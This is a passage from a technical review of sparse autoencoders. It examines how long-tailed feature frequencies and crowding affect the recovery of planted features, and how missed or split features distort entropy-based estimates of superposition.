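Choi and colleagues varied the tail systematically. They planted 3,072 independent features in 768 dimensions, with about 60 active per sample, and set the firing probabilities by Zipf's law with four different exponents. They trained each SAE for five passes over a million samples, with three random seeds. The table gives the average cosine between planted features and their paired latents, with explained variance in brackets:

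| SAE | Exponent 0 | Exponent 0.5 | Exponent 0.7 | Exponent 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 0.98 (0.67) | 0.97 (0.77) | 0.70 (0.57) | 0.33 (−0.07) |
| TopK | 0.98 (0.82) | 0.94 (0.79) | 0.89 (0.69) | 0.75 (0.52) |
| BatchTopK | 0.98 (0.81) | 0.93 (0.79) | 0.84 (0.59) | 0.74 (0.13) |
| Matryoshka | 0.82 (0.69) | 0.78 (0.63) | 0.71 (0.54) | 0.70 (0.44) |
| Matching pursuit | 0.99 (0.95) | 0.93 (0.90) | 0.25 (0.09) | 0.20 (−0.31) |

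Every type of SAE scores lower as the tail gets steeper. The ReLU SAE's score drops to 0.33 at an exponent of 1.0, where its explained variance is negative, meaning it reconstructs the activations worse than a constant guess at their average would. Because that SAE failed at its training task, its score is poor evidence about what a well-trained ReLU SAE would miss. Matching pursuit has the same problem in the last column, and nearly the same problem in the one before it.

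The ReLU SAE's failure comes partly from its dictionary. When Choi and colleagues kept the trained dictionary and solved for the best sparse activations on each sample, the explained variance stayed at about −0.06. A better encoder can't supply directions missing from a dictionary, but it can use the existing ones more accurately. For TopK at the same exponent, the same procedure raised the correlation between activations and planted strengths from 0.58 to 0.65. With equal frequencies, where the dictionary was nearly perfect, the correlation rose from 0.86 to 0.95.

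TopK gives clearer evidence about rare features because it still reconstructs reasonably well at every exponent. If each planted feature were either matched exactly or left at the chance level of 0.13, a score of 0.75 would mean that about 29% of the features were missing. The real scores are probably less sharply divided. Recovery falls as the tail steepens, but Choi and colleagues don't break the score down by firing probability, so their results don't directly show that the missing features are the rare ones.

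The setting with an exponent of 1.0 also differs from the others at the top of the distribution. Zipf's law would give the six most common features firing probabilities above 1, so Choi and colleagues cap them at 1. Those six features are active on every sample, and only their strengths vary. The cap also lowers the average number of active features from 60 to about 49. These changes could account for part of the drop in the last column. TopK's advantage may also be slightly inflated, because Choi and colleagues tried three values of k in each setting and reported the best.

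Lack of examples can't explain the drop. With 3,072 features and an exponent of 1.0, the rarest feature fires on one sample in 440, or about 2,300 times in the million training samples. By the averaging estimate used earlier for SynthSAEBench, about 210 labelled examples would be enough to reach a cosine of 0.9. The SAEs had over ten times as many examples, though without labels. Slow learning and competition from common features are therefore more likely causes.

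A steeper tail doesn't always lower the average. With 12,288 equally frequent features, TopK scored 0.18, close to the chance level of about 0.14. At an exponent of 1.0, it scored 0.36. When an SAE learns almost nothing from equally frequent features, making some of them more common lets it recover some.

### Agreement between runs as a substitute

Researchers can't compute any of these scores on a real network. Conjecture suggested comparing separately trained dictionaries of different sizes instead. It reasoned that two dictionaries that agree have probably both found the true features, because there is only one correct answer and incorrect dictionaries could differ in many ways.

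Choi and colleagues tested a version of this idea by comparing runs with different random seeds. Across their planted datasets and SAE types, agreement between runs correlated at 0.90 with recovery of the planted directions. But dictionaries can agree and still be wrong. With 3,072 features and an exponent of 0.7, two matching pursuit runs had an average cosine of 0.60 with each other but only 0.25 with the planted features. The runs may have learned the same blends of common features. On long-tailed data, agreement between seeds is therefore weaker evidence of recovery than the overall correlation suggests.

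### Separating the tail from the crowding

Korznikov and colleagues found much lower recovery on data that were more crowded and longer-tailed. The data had 3,200 independent features in 100 dimensions, with an average of 20 active per input. All four types of SAE had 3,200 latents and a target L0 of 20, so they had enough latents and the right sparsity.

In the long-tailed setting, firing probabilities ranged from 10⁻¹·² to 10⁻⁵·⁵. In the control, every feature fired with probability 0.00625, which keeps the average number of active features at 20.

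| SAE | Recovered, equal frequencies | Recovered, long tail |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 99.9% | 43% |
| BatchTopK | 0.1% (3 of 3,200) | 7–9% |
| JumpReLU | almost none | 7–9% |
| Matryoshka | almost none | 7–9% |

TopK's fall from 99.9% in the control to 43% is good evidence that the tail causes misses, since the dimensions, the number of features and the average number active were the same. But the other three SAEs also failed in the control, where no feature was rarer than any other, so the tail doesn't explain their low scores in the right-hand column. It seems to have helped them by making a few features common enough to find. Choi and colleagues' TopK SAEs showed the same pattern with 12,288 features.

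Crowding better explains why the other three failed. Choi and colleagues' control with an exponent of 0 resembles this one in many ways, with 3,072 independent, equally frequent features and the same distribution of strengths, but it has 768 dimensions instead of 100. BatchTopK scored 0.98 on it. By the earlier estimate, interference from other active features has a standard deviation of about 0.28 in Choi and colleagues' data and 0.45 in Korznikov and colleagues'.

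Crowding can't be the whole explanation, though, because TopK succeeded in the more crowded data. It failed on Choi and colleagues' 12,288 equally frequent features in 768 dimensions, a case that looks easier and has half as many features per dimension. The amount of training may explain this, since the two groups trained their SAEs differently and Korznikov and colleagues don't report how many planted samples they used.

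Korznikov and colleagues attribute TopK's success to its hard limit on active latents in every sample, which leaves less room for solutions that don't match the features. They also call its advantage an artifact of the simplified data, because on a language model TopK SAEs did little better than versions with frozen random components. That comparison is weak evidence because it relies on interpretability, probing and editing scores, and their main argument is that good scores on these measures don't prove an SAE has found the true features. So we can't tell from these scores whether TopK keeps its advantage on language models.

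### Which features the SAEs found

Korznikov and colleagues also broke recovery down by firing probability, so their results show directly that the missing features are the rare ones. Matryoshka SAEs found slightly more features of medium frequency but missed some of the most frequent ones.

The spread of probabilities makes it possible to calculate how much of the data the recovered features account for. When the probabilities are evenly spread over 4.3 powers of ten, the most frequent fraction q of the features produces a share of about

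1 − 10^(−4.3q)

of all firings. If each SAE recovered exactly the most frequent features, the results would look like this:

| Share of features recovered | Number of features | Share of all firings | Rarest feature recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | 224 | 50% | 1 sample in 32 |
| 9% | 288 | 59% | 1 sample in 39 |
| 43% | 1,376 | 99% | 1 sample in 1,100 |

TopK misses 57% of the features, but the missed features produce only about 1% of the firings. Since all features have the same distribution of strengths, recovering all the missed ones could improve the explained variance by only about 0.01, so the reconstruction loss provides almost no training signal for learning them.

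The features just below TopK's cut-off were probably not too rare to learn. By the averaging estimate, 36 labelled examples would give a cosine of 0.8, the threshold Korznikov and colleagues use. A feature that fires once in 1,100 samples fires 36 times in about 40,000 samples, which is a very small training set for an SAE. The rarest feature would need about 11 million samples, so features near the bottom of the range may still have had too few examples.

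### The same explained variance with different features

All four SAEs explained about 71% of the variance on the long-tailed data. Three of them recovered 7–9% of the features, which produce at most about 59% of the firings, so the rest of the explained variance must come from latents that match no single feature or from recovered latents that fit parts of other features. TopK had directions for features that produce 99% of the firings but still left 29% of the variance unexplained, probably because its encoder often failed to identify which of the crowded features were active.

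In so few dimensions, an SAE can reconstruct its input well while recovering few of the planted features. Suppose a procedure selects from 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, one at a time, always choosing the direction that best fits what is left of the input. The best direction has a cosine of about 0.35 with the remainder, so each pick removes about 12% of the remainder's squared length. After 20 picks, about 8% of the original squared length is left. This rough estimate suggests that a random dictionary with a good selection procedure could explain around 90% of the variance, well above the 71% explained by the trained SAEs. An ordinary encoder would do worse because it chooses all its latents at once. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that something similar happens when decoder directions stay close to their random starting points, though they don't claim to have confirmed it.

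Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found direct evidence of this effect in matching-pursuit SAEs, which pick latents this way. They kept the 16,384 features of SynthSAEBench and varied the number of dimensions from 256 to 1,536. As fewer dimensions made the space more crowded, explained variance fell for the other types of SAE but rose for matching pursuit, even though its MCC and F1 fell. The random-dictionary estimate also rises, from about 35% in 768 dimensions to about 70% in 256, with 4,096 latents and 25 picks. A more capable encoder can therefore improve the reconstruction by exploiting accidental overlaps between directions, without learning more of the features.

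### A dictionary with a quarter of the latents

In SynthSAEBench, unlike the other datasets, the SAEs have only a quarter as many latents as there are features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso chose this ratio because SAEs for language models probably also have fewer latents than the model has features. The benchmark mainly measures how good the learned latents are.

Two thirds of the features also belong to 128 trees of parent and child features, in which siblings never fire together. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained five types of SAE at several values of L0 from 15 to 45, with five seeds each. Matryoshka SAEs had the best MCC and F1 despite poor reconstruction, while matching-pursuit SAEs had the best reconstruction but poor MCC and F1. JumpReLU and BatchTopK SAEs performed similarly to each other, falling between these two.

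The best F1 was about 0.88. Increasing L0 improved recall but lowered precision. If each of the 4,096 latents detected a different feature with this F1 and every other feature scored zero, the average F1 over all planted features would be 0.22.

To find out how much better a detector could do, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained a supervised probe for each of the 4,096 most frequent features. A probe is a linear classifier that learns from labels showing when the feature is active. The probes reached an average F1 of 0.97, with precision of 0.98 and recall of 0.97. A linear classifier can therefore detect these features almost perfectly from the activations, so the SAEs' lower score isn't due to information missing from them.

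The probe and SAE scores aren't fully comparable. The probes had labels and a separately tuned threshold for each feature, and they covered exactly the most frequent features. The SAE score covers whichever features the latents matched. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* assumes that these are roughly the 4,096 most frequent, which fits the theory, but neither MCC nor F1 tests this assumption. There are no probe results for the other 12,288 features, so it isn't known how well a linear readout would detect the rare ones.

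SAEs can also get better at finding features' directions while getting worse at detecting when the features fire. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso made the features' strengths more variable, MCC rose for every type of SAE and F1 fell. They suggest that strong firings make a direction easier to find, while weak ones are hard to distinguish from interference. L1 SAEs had the best MCC when strengths varied most, which they couldn't explain.

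In another test, they lowered all the firing probabilities by the same factor and adjusted the SAEs' L0 to match. The ranking of the SAEs stayed broadly the same. But lowering all the probabilities together doesn't test what happens when the tail becomes longer relative to the common features.

Korznikov and colleagues also ran their four types of SAE on SynthSAEBench, and got a different ranking:

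| SAE | MMCS at L0 of 20 | MMCS at L0 of 100 | Explained variance at L0 of 20 | Explained variance at L0 of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.64 | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| JumpReLU | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.84 | 0.89 |
| BatchTopK | 0.32 | 0.49 | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| Matryoshka | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.77 | 0.84 |

TopK is again the best of the four, now on data with correlations and hierarchies, which suggests that its advantage isn't limited to the simplest data. Matryoshka is last, whereas Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found it to be the best on the same benchmark. Their Matryoshka SAEs used an auxiliary loss designed for that architecture, which improved results, and the two studies also used different scores.

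The scores in this table can't be averages over all 16,384 features for an SAE with 4,096 latents. With that many latents, the MMCS would be 0.35 if each latent matched one feature exactly and about 0.5 if each blended four features, both below the 0.83 in the table. Either Korznikov and colleagues trained wider SAEs than the benchmark recommends, or they averaged over latents instead of planted features. They don't give the width or say which average they used, so the two rankings can't be compared directly.

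### How rare the rarest features are

All these datasets have unequal frequencies, but their tails differ greatly in length:

| Data | Planted features | Dimensions | Highest firing probability | Lowest firing probability | Firings of the rarest feature per million samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korznikov and colleagues, long tail | 3,200 | 100 | 0.063 | 0.000003 | 3 |
| SynthSAEBench | 16,384 | 768 | 0.4 | 0.0005 | 500 |
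| Choi and colleagues, exponent 1.0 | 3,072 | 768 | 1 | 0.0023 | 2,300 |
| Choi and colleagues, exponent 1.0 | 12,288 | 768 | 1 | 0.0005 | 490 |

About half of Korznikov and colleagues' features are rarer than any feature in the other datasets. The Zipf exponent alone doesn't show this, because the lowest probability also depends on the number of features and how many are active at once.

The rare half of the features also affects the reconstruction loss far more in some datasets than in others. It produces about 10% of all firings in Choi and colleagues' data with 3,072 features and an exponent of 1.0, and about 8% with 12,288 features, but only 0.7% in Korznikov and colleagues' data. An SAE that ignored these features would therefore lose noticeable reconstruction accuracy on both of Choi and colleagues' datasets, but almost none on Korznikov and colleagues' data.

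The length of the tail strongly affects the percentage of features an SAE appears to recover. About 49% of Korznikov and colleagues' features have a firing probability of at least 0.0005, which is the lowest firing probability in SynthSAEBench. If TopK recovered features strictly in order of frequency, the 43% of all features it recovered would make up about 88% of that group. Under the same assumption, the other three SAEs would have recovered only 14–18% of the group, so they did badly even on features that SynthSAEBench would include.

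The only direct evidence in these studies on features rarer than about one sample in 2,000 comes from Korznikov and colleagues, who tested four types of SAE in a very crowded 100-dimensional space. Nobody has yet tested the same long tail in 768 dimensions, where interference is lower and several types of SAE recover common features well. Doing so would show how many misses are due to rarity and how many to crowding.

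## How missed features distort estimates of superposition

Researchers use SAEs to estimate how many features a layer represents per neuron. On a real network, they can count only what the dictionary contains, so the estimate omits features the SAE missed. A layer can then appear to have little or no superposition because its SAE found few of its features.

### From latent activations to a count

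The method of Bereska and colleagues starts by running a trained SAE over many samples and adding up each latent's activations. Latent j's share of the total is

sⱼ = E[zⱼ] / Σₖ E[zₖ]

where E is the average over samples. The entropy H measures how evenly the latents divide the total, and its exponential is the number of effective features, F:

H = −Σⱼ sⱼ ln sⱼ

F = e^H

The estimate of superposition is F divided by the number of neurons. Bereska and colleagues interpret a ratio above 1 as superposition and a ratio of 1 or less as no superposition.

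If n latents have equal shares, F is n. Two latents with shares of 0.9 and 0.1 give an F of 1.38. When a latent matches a planted feature exactly, its share is proportional to the feature's firing probability times the feature's average strength. Making every feature ten times rarer therefore changes neither the shares nor F.

Bereska and colleagues interpret F as the smallest number of neurons that could carry the features without interference. They base this on Shannon's source coding theorem, but that theorem is about how short a code for a stream of messages can be, and it is doubtful that it extends to neurons. A layer that stores 1,000 features as directions needs 1,000 dimensions to keep them all perpendicular, however rarely some of them fire. Bereska and colleagues give the example of a network with 1,000 interpretable features and an F of 50. In a layer of 100 neurons, those features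 would have to overlap, yet the ratio of F to neurons would be only 0.5.

The argument for using activations to measure the shares also has a gap. Bereska and colleagues derive a formula in which a latent's activation is its contribution to reconstruction divided by the penalty λ, so the activation would grow without limit as λ shrinks. Minimising the loss for a single feature of strength c gives an activation of c − λ/2 instead. The shares still describe how the latents divide the activation, but they don't measure what each latent adds to the reconstruction, which depends on the square of its strength.

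### A worked undercount

Suppose a layer of 100 neurons represents 1,000 equally strong features, with firing probabilities proportional to 1/rank. A plain count gives 10 features per neuron. Even a perfect SAE would give an F of about 180 and a ratio of 1.8, because entropy gives rare features little weight by design. Bereska and colleagues consider this an advantage over counting every latent above some threshold.

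Now suppose the SAE finds only the 100 most frequent features and has no other latents. F falls to about 40 and the ratio to 0.4. A researcher would conclude that the layer has no superposition, although it represents ten times as many features as it has neurons. (If the network itself had dropped the other 900 features, a low ratio would be correct.)

The effect of the missed features on the entropy depends on how much of the activation they account for and on how many of them share it:

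H = h(R) + R · H_found + (1 − R) · H_missed

R is the found features' share of the activation, H_found and H_missed are the entropies within each group, and h(R) is −R ln R − (1 − R) ln(1 − R). In the example, the 900 missed features account for 31% of the activation, but that share is spread so evenly among them that they alone would have an F of about 730. Leaving them out therefore lowers the total F by 78%.

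Missing a common feature can have the opposite effect. If the SAE missed only the most frequent feature, which has 13% of the activation, the remaining shares would be more even and F would rise from 180 to about 254. In this example, missing any one of the eight most common features raises F, and missing any other single feature lowers it. Since SAEs mostly miss rare features, F is more likely to be too low than too high.

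### Other ways to count

Ecologists have the same difficulty when they describe how many species live in a forest where a few are common and most are rare. They use a family of measures called Hill numbers, which Bereska and colleagues cite as the general form of F:

D_q = (Σⱼ sⱼ^q)^(1/(1−q))

The order q sets how much weight common types get. At q = 0, every type counts equally. As q approaches 1, the formula becomes e^H. At q = 2, it gives the participation ratio, which neuroscientists use to measure how many dimensions a population of neurons occupies. Here are the values for the worked example:

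| Order q | Measure | All 1,000 features | Only the top 100 | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Plain count | 1,000 | 100 | 90% |
| 1 | Effective features, F | 180 | 40 | 78% |
| 2 | Participation ratio | 34 | 16 | 52% |

The participation ratio changes least when the SAE misses rare features, but only because it gives them little weight. Even with a perfect SAE, it would give 0.34 features per neuron for the layer. The plain count is correct with a perfect SAE but is the easiest to distort, since it counts a spurious latent that fires once as a whole feature. Entropy is a compromise between the two. Changing the order of the measure doesn't recover information about features that have no latent.

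### The undercount depends on the tail

The same calculation works for other distributions of planted features. The table below assumes that the dictionary matches the most frequent features exactly and has no other active latents:

| Planted features | Neurons | F, all features | Features found | F, found features | Ratio, all and found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000, Zipf exponent 1 | 100 | 180 | 100 | 40 | 1.8 and 0.4 |
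| 16,384, Zipf exponent 0.5 | 768 | 12,300 | 4,096 | 3,100 | 16 and 4.1 |
| 3,200, long tail of Korznikov and colleagues | 100 | 880 | 1,376 | 815 | 8.8 and 8.1 |
| The same 3,200 | 100 | 880 | 224 | 220 | 8.8 and 2.2 |

The second row uses the same number of features, neurons and latents as SynthSAEBench, but replaces the benchmark's own scaling with a plain Zipf distribution. At an exponent of 0.5, F is nearly proportional to the number of features, so a dictionary with a quarter of the features gives about a quarter of the correct value.

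The third row corresponds to the 43% recovery that Korznikov and colleagues measured for TopK. Missing the other 57% of features lowers F by only 7%, because those features produce about 1% of the firings. F can therefore be nearly right even when the dictionary misses most of the features, so a stable or plausible F is not evidence that a dictionary is complete.

The fourth row uses the 7% recovery at the low end of their results. A real SAE with that recovery would probably have an F above 220, because Bereska and colleagues' formula includes every active latent, even those that match no feature. The SAE had 3,200 latents, and some of the unmatched ones were presumably still firing.

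### What the validation tested

Bereska and colleagues tested their measure on 100 toy networks, each of which compressed 20 planted features into 5 neurons. Feature i had an importance weight of 0.7^i, so the most important feature weighed almost 900 times as much as the least important. Features were absent from 0.1% to 99.9% of samples, depending on the network. Bereska and colleagues collected 10,000 activations from each network and trained L1 SAEs with 40 latents on them.

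The reference values came from applying the same entropy measure to the toy networks' weights. The estimates from the SAEs correlated with these references at 0.94. The only competing measure, based on the sum of squared weights, failed on the SAEs, giving values between 0.1 and 0.7 where the references ran from 1 to 4. The correlation is good evidence that F tracks differences in superposition among networks of this type.

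This experiment does not test what happens when a dictionary misses a long tail of rare features. All 20 features in each network had the same firing probability, so none had to compete with much more frequent ones. Even in the sparsest networks, where each feature fired on about 10 of the 10,000 samples, it was the only active feature on 98% of those. The SAEs also had twice as many latents as features.

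A correlation can't detect a constant undercount either. If every SAE gave half the right value of F, the correlation would still be 1. The networks would be ranked correctly, but a ratio that is really above 1 could appear to be below it.

The choice of reference also hides the effect of frequency, because column lengths show which features a network kept but not how often each one fires. This made little difference in the validation networks, where all the features in a network fired equally often. In the worked example, though, 1,000 columns of equal length would give a reference of 1,000, while a perfect SAE would give 180. So if someone repeated this validation on long-tailed data, the SAE estimates would look too low even if the SAEs recovered every feature. To avoid this, the experimenter would have to calculate the reference from the planted frequencies and strengths of the features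 that the network represents.

Bereska and colleagues also varied the SAE's settings. The correlation held over most of the range but fell when the penalty was extreme, when the dictionary was too small to represent the features, and when it was so large that features split. They attribute these failures to SAE training or the toy model, not to the measure. That distinction is little help to someone studying a real network, who can compute F only from an SAE and doesn't know how large the dictionary needs to be.

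### Comparing one network with another

Bereska and colleagues acknowledge that SAEs can miss features entirely, and that the approximation gets worse when some features are far more important than others. They recommend using F for comparisons rather than as an absolute count. They argue that changing the SAE's configuration shifts all the measurements, but that networks measured with the same configuration still give meaningful relative differences. They also describe F as the effective size of the alphabet in which a layer communicates, which is a different quantity from the number of features.

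Comparing two networks works if the SAE undercounts the features in both by about the same factor. That is plausible when the networks have similar tails, but not when the tails differ. The layer in the worked example has 1,000 features in 100 neurons, and it scores 0.4 when the SAE finds the top 100. Another layer of 100 neurons might store 60 equally frequent features in perpendicular directions. An SAE could easily find all 60, giving a ratio of 0.6, so the layer without superposition would score higher than the one with ten features per neuron.

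Better SAEs would correct that ranking, since the long-tailed layer would score 1.8. But F can still change while the number of features stays the same. If the exponent in the worked example rises from 1 to 1.2, the ratio falls from 1.8 to 0.69, even though all 1,000 features are still represented and recovered. F can also change within a single network when the data change. On inputs where the feature frequencies follow an exponent of 0.5, the original layer would have an F of about 790 instead of 180. Bereska and colleagues warn that F is sensitive to the data used for measurement, and this example suggests the effect can be large.

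In experiments by Bereska and colleagues, dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, reduced F by up to 50% in small networks. They propose that the networks stored features redundantly and so had room for fewer. Adversarial training, which trains a network on inputs altered to fool it, raised F up to twofold on two-class tasks and lowered it by up to 60% on ten-class tasks. They conclude that networks add features when they have spare capacity and prune them when they don't. Both explanations are reasonable, but a change in how unevenly the features fire could shift F by as much.

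The SAE settings could contribute too. In the adversarial experiments, λ stayed at 0.1 for every network. If a training method halves the strength of every feature, the correct F is unchanged, but the same penalty removes a larger fraction of each activation and sets more of the weak features to zero. SAEs with identical settings can therefore miss different proportions of features.

Gorton and Lewis (2025) reached the opposite conclusion using another SAE-based measure of superposition, reconstruction error at fixed sparsity. In ResNet18 image classifiers, the more robust models had lower error, which they took as support for the view that robust models have less superposition. Bereska and colleagues, using a modified ResNet18, found that F rose up to fourfold in the later layers. Shi and colleagues contrast the two studies and treat the question as unresolved. Both measures depend on how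 well the SAEs worked, and neither study could compare its SAEs with a list of true features.

Undercounting is most dangerous when a researcher concludes that a layer has no superposition. Bereska and colleagues reached that conclusion for small transformers that reverse or sort short sequences, with F at 12 for reversal and 10 for sorting. When they compressed the activations into fewer dimensions, the ratio rose no higher than 1, and further compression damaged the networks' performance. This loss of performance supports their conclusion without relying on an SAE. The sequences had at most five symbols, which leaves little room for a long tail of rare features. A low ratio in a language model would not have either kind of support.

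### Overcounting

An SAE can also make F too high by splitting features. If a latent with share s splits into k equally active latents that never fire together, the split multiplies F by k^s. In the worked example, splitting the most frequent feature into ten raises the F of the 100 found features from 40 to 62, while splitting the rarest feature hardly changes it.

Suppose the SAE in the example has 1,000 latents and uses them to split each of those 100 features into ten. F is then about 400, more than twice the correct value of 180, even though the dictionary still lacks 900 features. An SAE that misses the same features can therefore give a ratio of 0.4 or 4, depending on how it uses its spare latents. Missing and splitting are likely to occur together, because an SAE often lowers its loss more by refining a common feature than by learning a rare one. So a ratio above 1 is not a safe lower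 bound on superposition.

Bereska and colleagues tested for splitting on networks with 64 hidden neurons. Each network received three groups of four bits and a signal selecting one group, and had to determine whether that group contained an odd or even number of ones. They varied the dictionary size from half to 16 times the number of neurons. With the penalty λ at 0.1 or more, F levelled off as the dictionary grew. With λ at 0.01, F was still growing at the largest size, which they attribute to splitting. With λ at 10, the penalty suppressed the features altogether.

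The plateau is a useful check against splitting, but it doesn't show that the SAE has found every feature. F also levels off if the extra latents die, or if they represent features too rare to affect the entropy. A penalty strong enough to prevent splitting may suppress weak features, so a researcher who picks λ by looking for a plateau could undercount features instead of overcounting them.

A stronger penalty doesn't always prevent splitting either. Shi and colleagues describe a test by Makelov and colleagues in which the data came from two round clusters of points in 100 dimensions. At every penalty weight up to about 7, a dictionary of 1,000 random directions had a lower total loss, penalty included, than the best dictionary with two latents. An SAE that converged to such a solution could have an F in the hundreds for data with two true features.

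Makelov and colleagues also found splitting in the language model GPT-2 small, where at least ten latents shared a single two-valued property, the order in which two names appear. Each latent fired on a small, mostly separate set of prompts. As one remedy, Bereska and colleagues propose treating latents that always fire together as parts of one feature, but latents that divide a feature's inputs between them rarely fire together, so this method would count them separately. Bereska and colleagues also suggest comparing dictionaries of several sizes and counting only the features that separate consistently, which could work better for this kind of splitting.

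F can be correct even when the dictionary is wrong, because the formula does not use the latents' directions. In Korznikov and colleagues' control data, all 3,200 features fire equally often, so the correct F is 3,200. The BatchTopK SAE recovered only 3 of these features, but if its 3,200 latents fired about equally often, its F would still be close to 3,200.

### Figures for a language model

Bereska and colleagues applied the method to Pythia-70M, a small language model, using 20,000 passages of text and existing SAEs with 32,768 latents per layer. In one early MLP layer, about 21,000 latents were active, and the text of the study gives an F of 5,600. The layer has 512 outputs, so counting active latents gives a ratio of 41, and using F gives 11. The study's plot of all the layers shows 10,000 effective features for the same layer, or 20 per neuron, and the study doesn't explain the difference.

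Both figures are far above one effective feature per neuron, so missed features alone wouldn't lead anyone to conclude that the layer has no superposition. Splitting is a greater threat to the finding of superposition. If each true feature had split into 11 equal parts on average, an F of 5,600 would correspond to about one effective feature per neuron. These figures don't suggest that splitting was that severe, but they can't rule it out.

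The gap between 21,000 and 5,600 reflects how unevenly the latents divide the activation. It doesn't measure how many features are missing, because a feature without a latent is counted in neither number. F stopped changing after about 20,000 passages, so there was enough text to measure the shares of the latents the SAE had, but more text wouldn't account for the missing features because it can't add latents to a trained dictionary.

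Bereska and colleagues also compared layers and found that F rose in the early layers, fell in the middle ones and rose again towards the end. MLP layers had more effective features than attention layers. These comparisons assume that each layer's SAE misses and splits features to a similar extent. This assumption is harder to defend for different layers than for two versions of one layer, because the layers may have different tails and each has its own SAE.

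### Why ecologists' corrections don't carry over

Statisticians have methods for estimating how many species a survey has missed. *The Statistical Compass* (2026) traces them to Fisher, Corbet and Williams's work on animal populations and describes how Efron and Thisted later used the idea to estimate how many words Shakespeare knew but never wrote down. The number of species recorded only once or twice indicates how many more the survey would find with further effort. One common rule, the Good–Turing estimator, estimates the probability that the next individual belongs to an unseen species by dividing the number of species seen exactly once by the number of individuals observed. *Estimating the Shannon Entropy Using the Pitman--Yor Process* (2026) uses this rule in estimating entropy when some types are missing from the sample.

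The same correction doesn't apply to F, even though F comes from an entropy, because it accounts for types that haven't yet appeared in the sample, while an SAE misses features that have appeared many times. Suppose the most frequent feature in the worked example fires on 10% of samples. In a million samples, the latent for the feature at rank 100 fires about 1,000 times, so no latent fires exactly once. Good–Turing would therefore estimate that nothing is missing, although 31% of the activation belongs to features without latents.

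Survey methods assume that observers can recognise a new species when they see it, but when a feature without a latent fires, nothing in the SAE's output marks it as new. The correction could still help with latents that exist but fire very rarely. That is a much smaller problem, because such latents hardly affect F.

Reconstruction error is more promising, but it isn't enough either. The formula for the worked example needs both the missed features' share of the activation and their entropy, which depends on how many there are. The error gives at best a rough estimate of the share, and even that can mislead, because an SAE can leave a large error on features it has directions for.

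### No direct test on a long tail

Nobody appears to have tested the estimator on a network with long-tailed planted features. Shi and colleagues also found no trained network for which researchers had reported a feature count and checked it by recovering the features. They propose a stricter measure, the packing degree: the largest number of features per dimension that a single decoder of a given type can read back to a chosen accuracy. Each feature has its own accuracy score, so a rare feature counts as much as a common one. For the two on-off features stored as opposites in one dimension, the packing degree is 2 when they are sparse enough.

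The packing degree requires a list of the features, so it can't replace F on a real network, but it could serve as the reference in a test on planted data. Shi and colleagues note that a failed attempt at recovery can't establish that the packing degree is 1 or less, because another decoder might succeed. For the same reason, a low F can't establish that a layer has no superposition.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's generator accepts any distribution of firing probabilities, so an experimenter could keep the number of features fixed, vary the tail of the distribution, and compare F computed from the SAE with F computed from the planted frequencies and strengths. Recomputing F using only the latents that match a planted feature would separate the effect of missed features from the effects of splitting and spurious latents.

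Testing the estimator on a toy network would also require counting the features the network represents. Bal treats a feature as dropped if the squared length of its column is below 0.1, which would work once training has converged. *Superposition unifies power-law training dynamics* (2026) studies toy networks with suitable data: the firing probability of feature i is proportional to 1/i^a, with a above 1, and an average of one feature is active per sample.

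Such steep tails would severely test the measure itself. With a = 1.5 and equal average strengths, 1,000 features have an F of about 19, and adding more cannot raise it above 25. A layer of 100 neurons would then have a ratio of at most 0.25 even if it represented every feature and the SAE recovered them all.

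## Training methods that recover more rare features

Consistent Sparse Dictionary Learning (ConSDL), which has no encoder, achieves the best recovery so far on long-tailed planted data. An ordinary SAE computes all of a sample's activations in a single step, then uses them to update the dictionary. Choi and colleagues suspected that errors in these activations spoil the directions the dictionary learns, so ConSDL instead solves a small optimisation problem for each sample to find its activations.

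### Solving for each sample's activations

A training step of ConSDL goes as follows:

1. With the dictionary W and the bias b fixed, an iterative solver called FISTA looks for non-negative activations a that minimise ½‖x − Wa − b‖² + λ Σⱼ aⱼ. Each iteration changes the activations slightly to lower the squared error, subtracts a small amount from each, and sets any negative ones to zero.
2. The latents with non-zero activations stay selected, and the solver refits their activations without the penalty. This corrects shrinkage but can't switch on any new latents.
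3. For each active latent, the method finds the most similar latent that is active on the same sample. If their cosine is above a set margin, it adds a cost to the loss.
4. With the activations fixed, gradient descent updates the dictionary to reduce the squared error and the similarity cost, then rescales every column to length 1.

Unlike a one-layer encoder, the solver can account for interference from features it has already detected, so it is less likely to miss a rare feature whose signal overlaps with those of common ones.

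Refitting improves the dictionary updates. With this loss, the penalty lowers the activation of an isolated feature by λ, which leaves a reconstruction error of length λ each time the feature fires. This error shifts the direction of every latent active on the same sample. A latent for a rare feature has fewer updates over which to average out this noise.

Choi and colleagues tested ConSDL on 16 planted datasets in 768 dimensions, with four numbers of features and four Zipf exponents. The scores below are average cosines between planted features and their paired latents:

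| Planted features | ConSDL, exponent 0 | ConSDL, exponent 0.7 | ConSDL, exponent 1.0 | TopK, exponent 1.0 | Dead latents at exponent 1.0, ConSDL and TopK |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,072 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.75 | 13 and 22 |
| 6,144 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.55 | 23 and 200 |
| 9,216 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.45 | 83 and 573 |
| 12,288 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.36 | 154 and 1,723 |

They describe recovery as near-perfect in all 16 settings. That description fits the lower exponents, but an average of 0.92 could still include a fair number of misses. If every feature were either matched exactly or left at the chance level, about 9% of the 12,288 features would be missing. If the weak matches all scored just under 0.8, up to 40% of the features could fail a recovery test with a threshold of 0.8. The scores aren't broken down by firing probability, so they don't show whether the weakest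 matches belong to the rarest features.

At an exponent of 1.0, ConSDL also activated between 103 and 128 latents per sample, although only about 50 planted features were active. Its activations still had an average correlation of at least 0.90 with the planted strengths, so the extra activations were probably weak. They don't fully explain ConSDL's advantage over TopK, because with 12,288 equally frequent features, ConSDL scored 0.98 using 63 latents per sample, while TopK scored 0.18 using 60.

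ConSDL chooses its active latents with an L1 penalty, so the penalty must not by itself prevent recovery of a moderately long tail of rare features. This agrees with the earlier calculation that the penalty removes the same share of a latent's value however often the latent fires.

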